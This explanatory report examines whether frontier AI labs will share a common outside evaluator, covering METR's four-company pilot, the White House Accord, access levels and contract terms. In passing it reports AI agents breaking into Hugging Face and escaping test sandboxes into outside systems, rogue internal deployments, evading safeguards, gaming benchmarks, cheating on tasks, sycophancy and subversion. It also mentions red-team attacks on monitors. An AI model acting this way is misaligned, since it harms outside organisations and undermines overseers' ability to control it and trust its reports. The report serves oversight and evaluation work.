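# Will AI labs agree to a common third-party evaluator? Competition, trade secrets and shared external testing

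## What a common evaluator means and what labs have promised

Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or examines its safety practices. Some evaluators are small nonprofits, like METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Others are large commercial firms, like the consultancy Accenture. Each lab chooses its own evaluators and negotiates separately with each one over how long it may test, what it may see and what it may publish.

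In September 2026 these five labs and the chipmaker Nvidia each promised, in an accord with the White House, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. As of 4 December 2026 that promise stands, with a first deadline at the end of the month, but none of the six has promised to use the same auditor as a rival. A common evaluator would be a single evaluating body that several competing developers accept. Whether the labs will agree to one depends partly on which of four different arrangements "common" describes.

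### Same body, same standard, same tests, or mutual recognition

Take two invented labs, Alder and Birch, each about to release a model that knows a good deal of virology.

They could share an evaluating body. Both might hire the same nonprofit, with Alder asking it to test whether the finished model could coach a novice through laboratory work and Birch asking it to criticise the reasoning in an internal risk report. Because the two assessments would cover different things, no reader could use them to rank the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic come close to this arrangement, which needed no agreement between them. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and by October it was also reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants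 Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Alder and Birch could share a standard. Alder might hire a nonprofit and Birch a consultancy, with both evaluators following one written document on testing time, access and conflicts of interest but designing their own tests. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted such a document, AEF-1, which lists minimum operating conditions, and they publish disclosures against it. SecureBio's disclosure on Astra, which NPR describes, shows the limits of a standard that evaluators have adopted and labs have not. OpenAI agreed to five business days and SecureBio received four, while an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more, according to AEF-1. The standard made the shortfall visible but did not prevent it. A common standard is weaker than a common evaluator, but labs give up less because each still decides whom to let in.

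Alder and Birch could share tests, with Alder's own staff and Birch's consultants putting the same questions to the two models but with no common body and no common rules on access or reporting. Labs already do much of this through benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can grade. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* put benchmarks at around 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, with a virology test from SecureBio among the three most common. Epoch AI also considers benchmarks the only type of evaluation whose results outsiders can easily compare numerically across labs. But the scores are comparable only if both labs ran the test in the same way. If Alder allowed its model ten attempts at each question and Birch allowed one, the scores would mean different things, and outsiders might not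 know.

Lastly, they could recognise each other's results. Suppose both labs buy the same sandbox, a sealed computing environment for testing AI agents. Alder's evaluator examines it and finds it sound. Birch accepts that finding instead of paying its own evaluator to repeat the work, and Alder does the same when Birch's evaluator has examined something. The evaluators, their standards and their test methods could all differ; Birch only has to trust the competence of the evaluator its competitor chose.

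### What evaluators do, and when it amounts to an audit

NPR divides evaluators' work into tests of what a model can do, tests for problematic behaviour, and assessments of a company's safety protocols. A capability test might check whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a company's network. If it can, the developer can train the model to refuse such requests from the general public. A behavioural test looks for lying or for actions that nobody assigned. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects evaluators assessing safety protocols to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a lab follows the training, deployment and safeguards practices it claims to follow.

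An audit measures a company's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard, using non-public information, and concludes whether the company met that standard. An evaluation can be less demanding, since an evaluator can test a public chatbot and report the results without setting a pass mark. When people began to describe METR as the labs' auditor, it wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. METR explained that it had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release, and it lacked the access that a proper evaluation would have required.

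Evaluators are cautious about how much a test result proves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, evaluators cannot tell from its answers alone, which is one reason they want to see more than answers.

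### The ladder of access

The lowest level of access is the public interface, the chat window or API that any customer can use. An evaluator with only this access tests the finished product with its filters switched on, usually after release, when it is too late for a bad result to delay it.

The value of access to unreleased models depends on which version the evaluator gets and for how long. OpenAI gave several early versions of GPT-4 to METR, which was then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. The team could not fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples to bring out hidden abilities), and it never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged in documentation quoted by METR that the released version had improved in areas that had limited the earlier ones, and that a reliable judgement would need further tests. Evaluators still have little time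 in 2026. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

A lab can go further and show the evaluator raw chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer. Labs often withhold this text from customers, but it can be the best available sign that a model suspected it was being tested, or considered breaking a rule and decided against it. With internal documents, such as training records, incident logs and unredacted risk reports, the evaluator can check the company as well as the model.

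The highest level of access includes private interviews with staff and a desk in the building. In an embedded evaluation, outside assessors work inside the developer with access to some of its internal systems and people. NDTV reported that Anthropic has given six METR employees roughly this kind of access, excluding customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. The levels are not strictly ordered, since a lab could grant interviews while withholding chains of thought. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

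Agreements between labs and evaluators also cover more than access. The documents that tell an evaluator most about a model's risks may contain trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A lab may therefore ask for a redaction right, which lets it remove specified information from the published report, or an approval right, which lets it decide whether the report is published. A silent exit lets a participant leave an assessment without the public being told. Where one evaluator serves rival labs, the contract may impose a cooling-off period, during which the evaluator's staff may not work at or assess a competing developer. Because of these clauses, two labs could give the same evaluator the same level of access and still leave the public with very different amounts of information.

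### From informal pilots to public pledges

Outside testing of frontier models began as a favour between people who knew each other, though labs made it sound more impressive. Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that July that Anthropic had "submitted its models to independent evaluators". METR later described the evaluators' work up to then, on GPT-4 and Claude, as "informal pilots". Also in July, the Biden administration published voluntary commitments in which OpenAI, Anthropic and others promised internal and external security testing.

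In 2024 one critic reviewed the labs' publications and complained that they barely used external evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. The critic found only one recent case of a lab giving a specialist evaluator access to a model before release, when Google DeepMind gave the UK government's AI Safety Institute limited access. However, Google had also given a set of unnamed outside groups several weeks with an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn off its safety filters. Evaluators and labs disagreed about why external testing was rare. METR thought labs' reluctance to share access was a bigger obstacle than any shortage of evaluators, while an Anthropic employee doubted that any third party could yet perform a strong audit.

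The 2023 commitments did not become much firmer over time. In late 2024, before the change of president, a reporter asked 16 of the signatories whether they would keep to them, and only some explicitly said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

By 2026 the labs' language had changed. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. He modelled the proposal on aircraft certification (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). In July, during a security evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited that incident as one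 of two reasons for slowing the development of more capable models. He also pledged that Anthropic would give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", who would verify that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also called on governments to require the same arrangement at other frontier companies.

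Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that the idea was great and that "we will do the same", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but did not commit his company to anything.

Altman promised the same type of arrangement as Amodei, but not necessarily the same evaluator. Amodei had named METR only as an example of a suitable evaluator, and OpenAI could meet the exact terms of its promise with an organisation that Anthropic had never dealt with. The essay comes closest to a common undertaking in its second step, in which labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Anthropic did not commit to that step unilaterally, because it requires other labs to take part, and Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without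 government support. In November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists "testing and auditing" and "embedded evaluators" as separate principles, so a lab would need both under his scheme.

METR has meanwhile run a pilot that took in four companies, and government institutes test models under agreements of their own.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

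On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document whose commitments fill a single page. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting without signing, as did the heads of AMD and Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to four layers of controls:

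1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
3. "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls from outside;
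4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal and external reviewers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord's wording on the external layer, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, gives companies considerable discretion. A company may use an evaluator instead of an auditor, so it could comply without anyone measuring it against a stated standard. The National Law Review found no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or requirement to publish results. The government has no role in selecting or approving auditors. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, also notes that the signatories did not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The Accord offers a route to one of the four meanings of "common", since the companies agreed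 to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Zuckerberg called the document a starting point for industry-wide standards.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the gap as a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is reasonable, but she has an interest in the answer because her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It carries no penalties, but it may acquire some legal weight. *What's In A Name?* (2 November 2026), an article by the law firm Arnold & Porter, argued that voluntary commitments of this sort can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court hearing a negligence claim, for instance, may look at what careful companies in the industry ordinarily do. If most of them come to employ an outside auditor, a lab would have to explain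 why it had none, but not why it used a different one from its rivals.

The six signatories agreed to deadlines on 3 December, when their representatives met members of the administration's AI task force. SpaceX represented xAI. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* identifies the task force as the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to the White House statement, which Reuters summarised, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due on the same date. It is unclear whether the six will write these standards together or separately, and only a joint set would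 be a step towards a common approach.

The statement also describes the outsider's job differently from the Accord. In September the companies promised an auditor or evaluator who would assess whether their controls work; in December they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Read literally, the December wording describes continuing work by a paid firm, which would suit Accenture better than METR. NPR reports that METR accepts free use of AI companies' products but no other payment from them. However, a press statement may not be worded precisely enough to support this reading, and Anthropic clearly regards METR as part of its response. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) placed its announcement of METR's new access alongside the company's signing of the Accord.

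The White House named no auditor for any of the six, and the timetable has no step for them to choose one together. A company that starts looking now has four weeks. Almost five weeks passed between Amodei's pledge and the announcement that METR's team had begun to receive access, even though Anthropic had already been working with METR for a year.

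## The case that labs will share an evaluator voluntarily

Four of the five labs have already shared an evaluator voluntarily. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their best internal models, and METR wrote one public report covering all of them. No law required this, and the White House Accord came half a year later. People still disagree about how much the labs conceded and whether they would do it again on stricter terms.

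### Why a lab might want the evaluator its rivals use

The incidents of 2026 left labs with a credibility problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI held much of the evidence about what had happened and had an obvious interest in how the incident was portrayed. Anthropic was in a similar position after it disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems. METR documented the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, and by early October it was investigating Anthropic's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

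A lab cannot easily repair its credibility by publishing everything. Anthropic says some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a similar reason, writing that outsiders and policymakers struggle to tell how fast AI is progressing because most research happens inside the labs. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time, so prospective investors also had reason to want an outside view.

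A shared evaluator gives a lab more of this credibility than one that works for nobody else. If it has already criticised Birch, one of the two invented labs, it is easier to believe when it finds nothing wrong at Alder. It can also show how one lab's results compare with others'. Suppose Alder admits that its agents sometimes cheat on difficult tasks. On its own, the admission makes Alder look careless. If the evaluator reports the same behaviour at four labs, readers learn that the problem is common in the industry, and the admission hurts Alder's reputation less.

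Before the pilot began, METR had set a goal of regularly assessing whether the frontier AI industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control (*November 2025 progress report*, 2025). Such an assessment depends partly on private information from every lab. For example, a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought is much more useful if the model cannot do complicated reasoning without writing it down. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used information about the models' architecture to conclude that the most capable model at each of the four companies had this limitation. With access to only one lab, METR could not have reached that conclusion about the other three.

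The labs have also had several years to get used to METR. METR's *Featured Research* lists twelve model evaluations it carried out with the developer's cooperation, starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. All twelve were of OpenAI or Anthropic models. METR has also piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and xAI has given it model access and free use. Every lab that signed the Accord therefore has some working relationship with METR, although xAI's appears to be much more limited than the others.

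### How METR's four-company pilot worked

Most outside tests cover one model shortly before its release. METR's pilot instead assessed companies, and METR designed it to be repeated at regular intervals, regardless of release dates. A lab's staff use its best agents before customers do, so an agent could do damage inside the company before a pre-release test, or even if the lab never releases it.

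METR wanted to know whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. The procedure had six steps:

1. METR made agreements with the participating companies. It did not need them to negotiate with one another.
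2. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. Each also answered questions about matters it had not made public: what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly its models were improving.
3. METR tested the models and combined the results with what the companies had told it and with published research. It used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Companies also reported incidents to METR privately.
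4. METR wrote a private report for each company.
5. Each company decided which non-public information about itself METR could disclose.
6. METR wrote a single public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments, then published on 19 May.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust.

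This procedure let the companies control the facts but not METR's conclusions. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval, whereas the pilot agreements gave no company the right to approve the industry report. If Meta, for example, had disliked a conclusion about the industry, it could have withheld a supporting fact about itself, but it could not have made METR drop the conclusion or cancel the report.

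METR also thought the access improved its work, because it could describe the limits of the risk without caveats that earlier projects had needed. Labs therefore have a reason to share more voluntarily, since doing so can get them a more definite answer. An evaluator with only a few days and access to only the finished product often has to write that it cannot rule something out, which helps neither the public nor a lab with good safeguards.

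### The terms that brought four rivals in

METR disclosed the pilot's terms and wrote that it had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of some of its non-public information. The four names on the report are weaker evidence than they seem, because outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew.

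The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction in the report only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. The report therefore left out several interesting details that supported its main claims without telling the reader. Anonymisation also meant that readers might learn that an agent at some company had evaded a safeguard, but could not ask that company whether it had fixed the problem. But a company will probably report fewer embarrassing incidents if it expects to be named in connection with each one.

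METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. A ranking would be useful to customers, insurers and legislators, but it is presumably what each company would fear most from an evaluator that had also evaluated its rivals. Leaving it out made participation safer for the companies. It also meant that an industry-wide conclusion could include a lab with poor safeguards without readers knowing, and that a careful lab got no public credit. The lack of credit is a serious drawback for a company that joins mainly to gain credibility.

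METR held back more than its contracts required. It wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It did not often push back on redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the central question. Many careful authors would cut such claims, but METR said openly that its relationships were part of the background. A commenter on the published summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

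That was a fair reading in May. It may be less accurate since the incidents in July, because a lab that wants the public to believe its account of a break-in has few well-known evaluators to turn to, and METR can refuse. METR's bargaining position should improve as labs need outside credibility more. If it does, later evaluations should not require the concessions made in the pilot.

The pilot shows that fear of leaks to rivals does not always stop labs from sharing an evaluator. Four direct competitors showed their strongest internal models and raw chains of thought to an organisation that was examining the other three in the same month. The pilot is much weaker evidence that labs would accept a common evaluator with the power to embarrass them, because each lab could withdraw, delete details and expect not to be ranked. The labs also made no joint agreement, since each accepted METR separately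 and METR combined the results.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct form of cooperation, each running its in-house alignment tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3 and o4-mini. The companies gave each other API access and relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, but they did not exchange unreleased models.

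Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model except o3 was to some degree sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes.

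Both companies published some results that favoured the other, and Anthropic's praise for o3 is more believable because it came from a competitor. But rivals are awkward evaluators. Each company had designed its tests around its own models and knew those models far better than the other's, so the results did not allow a fair ranking. Readers may also suspect that a harsh finding is marketing, or that a mild one is meant to earn mild treatment in return, since each company is waiting to see what the other will publish about it. A neutral body would give readers less reason for this suspicion because it has no competing model to sell.

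Access between rivals also depends on their relations. On 1 August, after the tests but before publication, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because OpenAI had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but OpenAI's ability to test Claude now depended on an exception made by a competitor during a dispute.

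Mutual testing would also be hard to make more detailed or extend to more labs. A lab can give a neutral evaluator its training records under a confidentiality agreement, but it would be very unlikely to give them to the company most able to profit from them. If five labs each tested the other four, they would need ten bilateral agreements and produce 20 sets of results. With one common evaluator, they would need five agreements. The 2025 exercise shows that two rivals can cooperate publicly on safety testing, but it is a poor model for the detailed examination of company practices that METR attempted the following spring.

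### METR's October proposal

On 14 October 2026 METR published *Our approach to working with AI companies*, in which it set out how developers could work with it to produce and share evidence on the risk of losing control of AI. As METR summarises it, the work falls under three headings:

- **Alignment:** what do incidents inside the company reveal, and could training be suppressing signs of something worse?
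- **Control:** could the company's internal agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
- **AI R&D acceleration:** how much is automation speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company?

Each lab could still sign its own contract. But if several accepted the proposal, the same body would ask them all the same questions, which is closer to a common evaluator than unrelated engagements with METR would be.

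The proposal also addresses one of the pilot's weaknesses. A company may still redact information, but METR has the right to disclose the redaction and to say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. Readers would at least know when the evidence was incomplete.

Anthropic announced METR's employee-level access the next day, on terms that went further in some respects. The company cannot veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Compared with the pilot, the terms changed as follows:

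| | Pilot, February to March 2026 | Anthropic's terms for METR, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Four | One |
| Right to stop publication | None over the industry report | None |
| What a company may redact | Any non-public information about itself | Information in narrow, predefined categories |
| What readers learn about redactions | METR noted those it judged highly relevant | METR may describe them and say whether it thinks they were justified |

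The October terms limit what a company may redact and let METR tell readers more about what is missing, but only Anthropic has announced them. They will also take time to show results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks later, but the process had begun earlier in the year, and Anthropic could still redact any non-public information. Anthropic also has not extended the new terms to everyone it works with. SecureBio, which carries out narrower reviews, still needs the company's approval to publish, according to Infobae.

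Tom's Guide points out that the companies being examined still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks those outsiders investigate and what reaches the public. The October proposal would reduce that control, but only at companies that choose to accept it.

### Cotra's argument for evidence before certification

Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, says in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) that she ran the multi-company process behind the pilot report. She writes on her own blog in a personal capacity. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued in the autumn that the executives and politicians then discussing auditors had the order wrong, and that labs should produce and publish much more evidence about whether they are safe before outsiders certify that they are.

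Cotra argues that labs' claims are too general to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no lab has made a set of public claims that covers all the important questions. A building inspector can measure a staircase against a written rule, but an auditor can't do the same when a lab describes its safeguards against loss of control as adequate, because there is no settled method for testing whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Labs report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

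She does want common standards eventually, enforced uniformly across the industry and across borders. But people cannot write sensible standards without knowing how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and how well those measures work. Third parties should therefore act more like scientists than inspectors, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

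She thinks publication would help the labs themselves. Companies need to know enough about one another's safety practices to copy them and find out whether they work. Sharing that detail privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult, and she says attempts to set up private exchanges between labs have proved very hard. So researchers read rivals' papers and risk reports, which usually leave out the practical detail they need. Published evidence would also let scientists outside AI companies take part, and they gain much less from speed. It would expose weak evaluators too. Nobody can tell whether an evaluator did its job well if it spends a month inside a lab and gives only a one-line verdict. Requiring evaluators to explain their evidence and methods would make it harder for a lab to get away with hiring a friendly one.

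Details that are useful for safety may also help rivals make faster progress. When Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report, McCandlish wrote that describing exactly what was driving its progress would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Cotra accepts that intellectual property and limited staff time will keep evaluators from publishing everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and the code. Cotra's proposal should work best for evidence that helps rivals with safety and little else, such as how often a monitoring system misses bad behaviour. It works less well for the causes of rapid progress, because the evidence on risk may also be the trade secret.

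Cotra may also be too pessimistic about what auditors can do now. An auditor with access to a lab's logs could answer factual questions this month, such as whether the lab's monitoring covers all of its internal agents, without a settled science of alignment. Amodei's idea of checking a lab's practices in detail mostly concerns such questions. Cotra calls verification valuable and objects mainly to putting it first. She works at METR, so she also has a professional interest in the kind of investigation she recommends, though her proposal would make METR's own mistakes easier to find.

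Cotra's argument changes what labs would have to accept. A certifier can fail a lab, so labs have reason to resist a strict one or look for a lenient one. An investigator who publishes evidence sets no pass mark, which may be part of why four companies could tolerate the pilot, but the published evidence exposes more of what a lab knows. Her approach also makes it less important that every lab use the same evaluator. If two evaluators publish their methods and evidence in full, other scientists can compare their work and see where one was less thorough. Comparing verdicts alone is of little use unless the same people reached both.

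### No second industry report yet

In May, METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. As of 23 November, its *Updates* contained no second report covering several companies. METR lists another risk assessment exercise from August to October 2026, but each assessment it has published from those months covers only one company.

Some of that work still supports the voluntary case. In March METR had published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. An Anthropic employee had proposed the project separately from the pilot, and METR said it hoped to do the same elsewhere. In October it published the results of another three-week exercise, conducted at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Within the same year, two rivals had let the same organisation test their internal defences and announce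 that it had found weaknesses.

Google's and Meta's willingness is less clear. They took part in the pilot, but METR lists no separate assessment of either company. They may be willing to appear only in a group report that avoids comparisons, or METR may have assigned its limited staff to the companies that had incidents. A second industry report under the October terms would help settle this, because all four companies would have to accept that METR could tell the public what they had removed. METR has not announced a date for one.

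## The case for each lab choosing several evaluators

The two labs that have given outsiders the most access have each divided assessments among several organisations. In October Anthropic announced three tiers of access for different evaluators, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four firms. OpenAI presents this variety as an advantage, saying it wants "a healthy assessment ecosystem with diverse expertise and approaches", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

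### The arguments against a single evaluator

The risks that evaluators look for have little in common. An evaluator needs people who have worked in a laboratory to judge whether a model could coach a novice through growing a virus. Finding out whether a model conceals its intentions requires machine-learning researchers who can read chains of thought and query unfinished versions of the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other areas. OpenAI lets outside teams use their own methods in such assessments.

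Specialists also catch mistakes that others would miss. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey about model use to judge the risk from automated AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the chapter on that risk in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and it knew from its earlier research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. SecureBio would probably not have noticed these problems, just as METR would be a poor judge of a virology protocol.

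This is a good reason to involve many kinds of expert, but a weaker reason to involve many organisations, because a common body could hire virologists and machine-learning researchers or pay specialist groups to do parts of the work.

Labs also prefer to extend trust gradually. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, had worked with OpenAI on several projects before OpenAI agreed to let Apollo's staff inside the company. METR first evaluated Anthropic's Claude models in early 2023, more than three years before Anthropic gave it employee-level access. A new common evaluator would have no such history with any lab. A lab that gave it training records would be relying partly on its competitors' judgement that the evaluator was trustworthy.

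A common evaluator would also hold secrets from every lab. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its publicly accessible systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But an organisation that kept training records and raw chains of thought from six companies would attract more capable attackers. If several evaluators each hold part of the material, one break-in exposes less of it. But OpenAI now has to worry about leaks from four outside organisations, so the chance of some leak may rise, though the worst possible leak would be smaller.

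Mistakes can also spread through a shared supplier. According to ITPro, a testing firm called Irregular was the source of "misconfigurations" that led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A second evaluator can help catch the first one's errors. If each evaluator had a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, two working independently would both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The real gain will be smaller, because evaluators learn from one another's methods and depend on records that the same lab supplies. Four evaluators reading the same logs could all overlook an incident that the lab never logged.

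A sole evaluator would also have a lot of power. If it used a bad method, labs could not turn to another evaluator, and if it took little interest in a risk, perhaps no evaluator with inside access would examine that risk. METR has said it does not want to discourage people from starting competing organisations. But a lab that can pick its evaluators can also avoid the strict ones.

The last argument is that a single evaluator may not have enough staff to assess every lab. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team of that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, training documents and incident reports. Even teams of six at each of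 the six companies that signed the White House Accord would require 36 people. METR could afford to grow, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. But CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a field that is still a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits.

However, dividing the work does not create more experts. If Alder and Birch, the two invented labs, hire four evaluators each, the eight teams will recruit from the same small pool. Each team will also have to learn a lab's systems, and the lab's staff will have to answer its questions. A common evaluator could build its tools once and reuse them. The shortage of capacity is therefore a reason not to rely on METR alone, but it is not a reason for every lab to have a separate set of evaluators.

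### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's tiers differ in how much an evaluator sees and whether it needs permission to publish. Reuters described them as follows:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge these in public.
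3. Evaluators in the third tier have access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those in the second tier.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

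Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture could matter because METR relied on such information in the spring pilot to judge whether models could do complicated reasoning silently. METR may find it hard to make the same judgement at Anthropic unless the company answers that specific question.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and greater freedom to publish after its review of the August report. Supporters of letting each lab choose several evaluators recommend building trust case by case in this way. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator that hopes to do so has a reason to soften its criticism.

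Anthropic is working on an arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, that would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended, a much broader brief than SecureBio's. Reuters gave no tier for Faculty, but reported that all of Anthropic's evaluator partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to have suitable expertise and to be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or receiving its funding.

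### OpenAI's first four assessors

OpenAI did not publish a ladder of tiers. It gave each of its four assessors a different job, with access to match.

Apollo Research will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of its successors. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will assess four claims:

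- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
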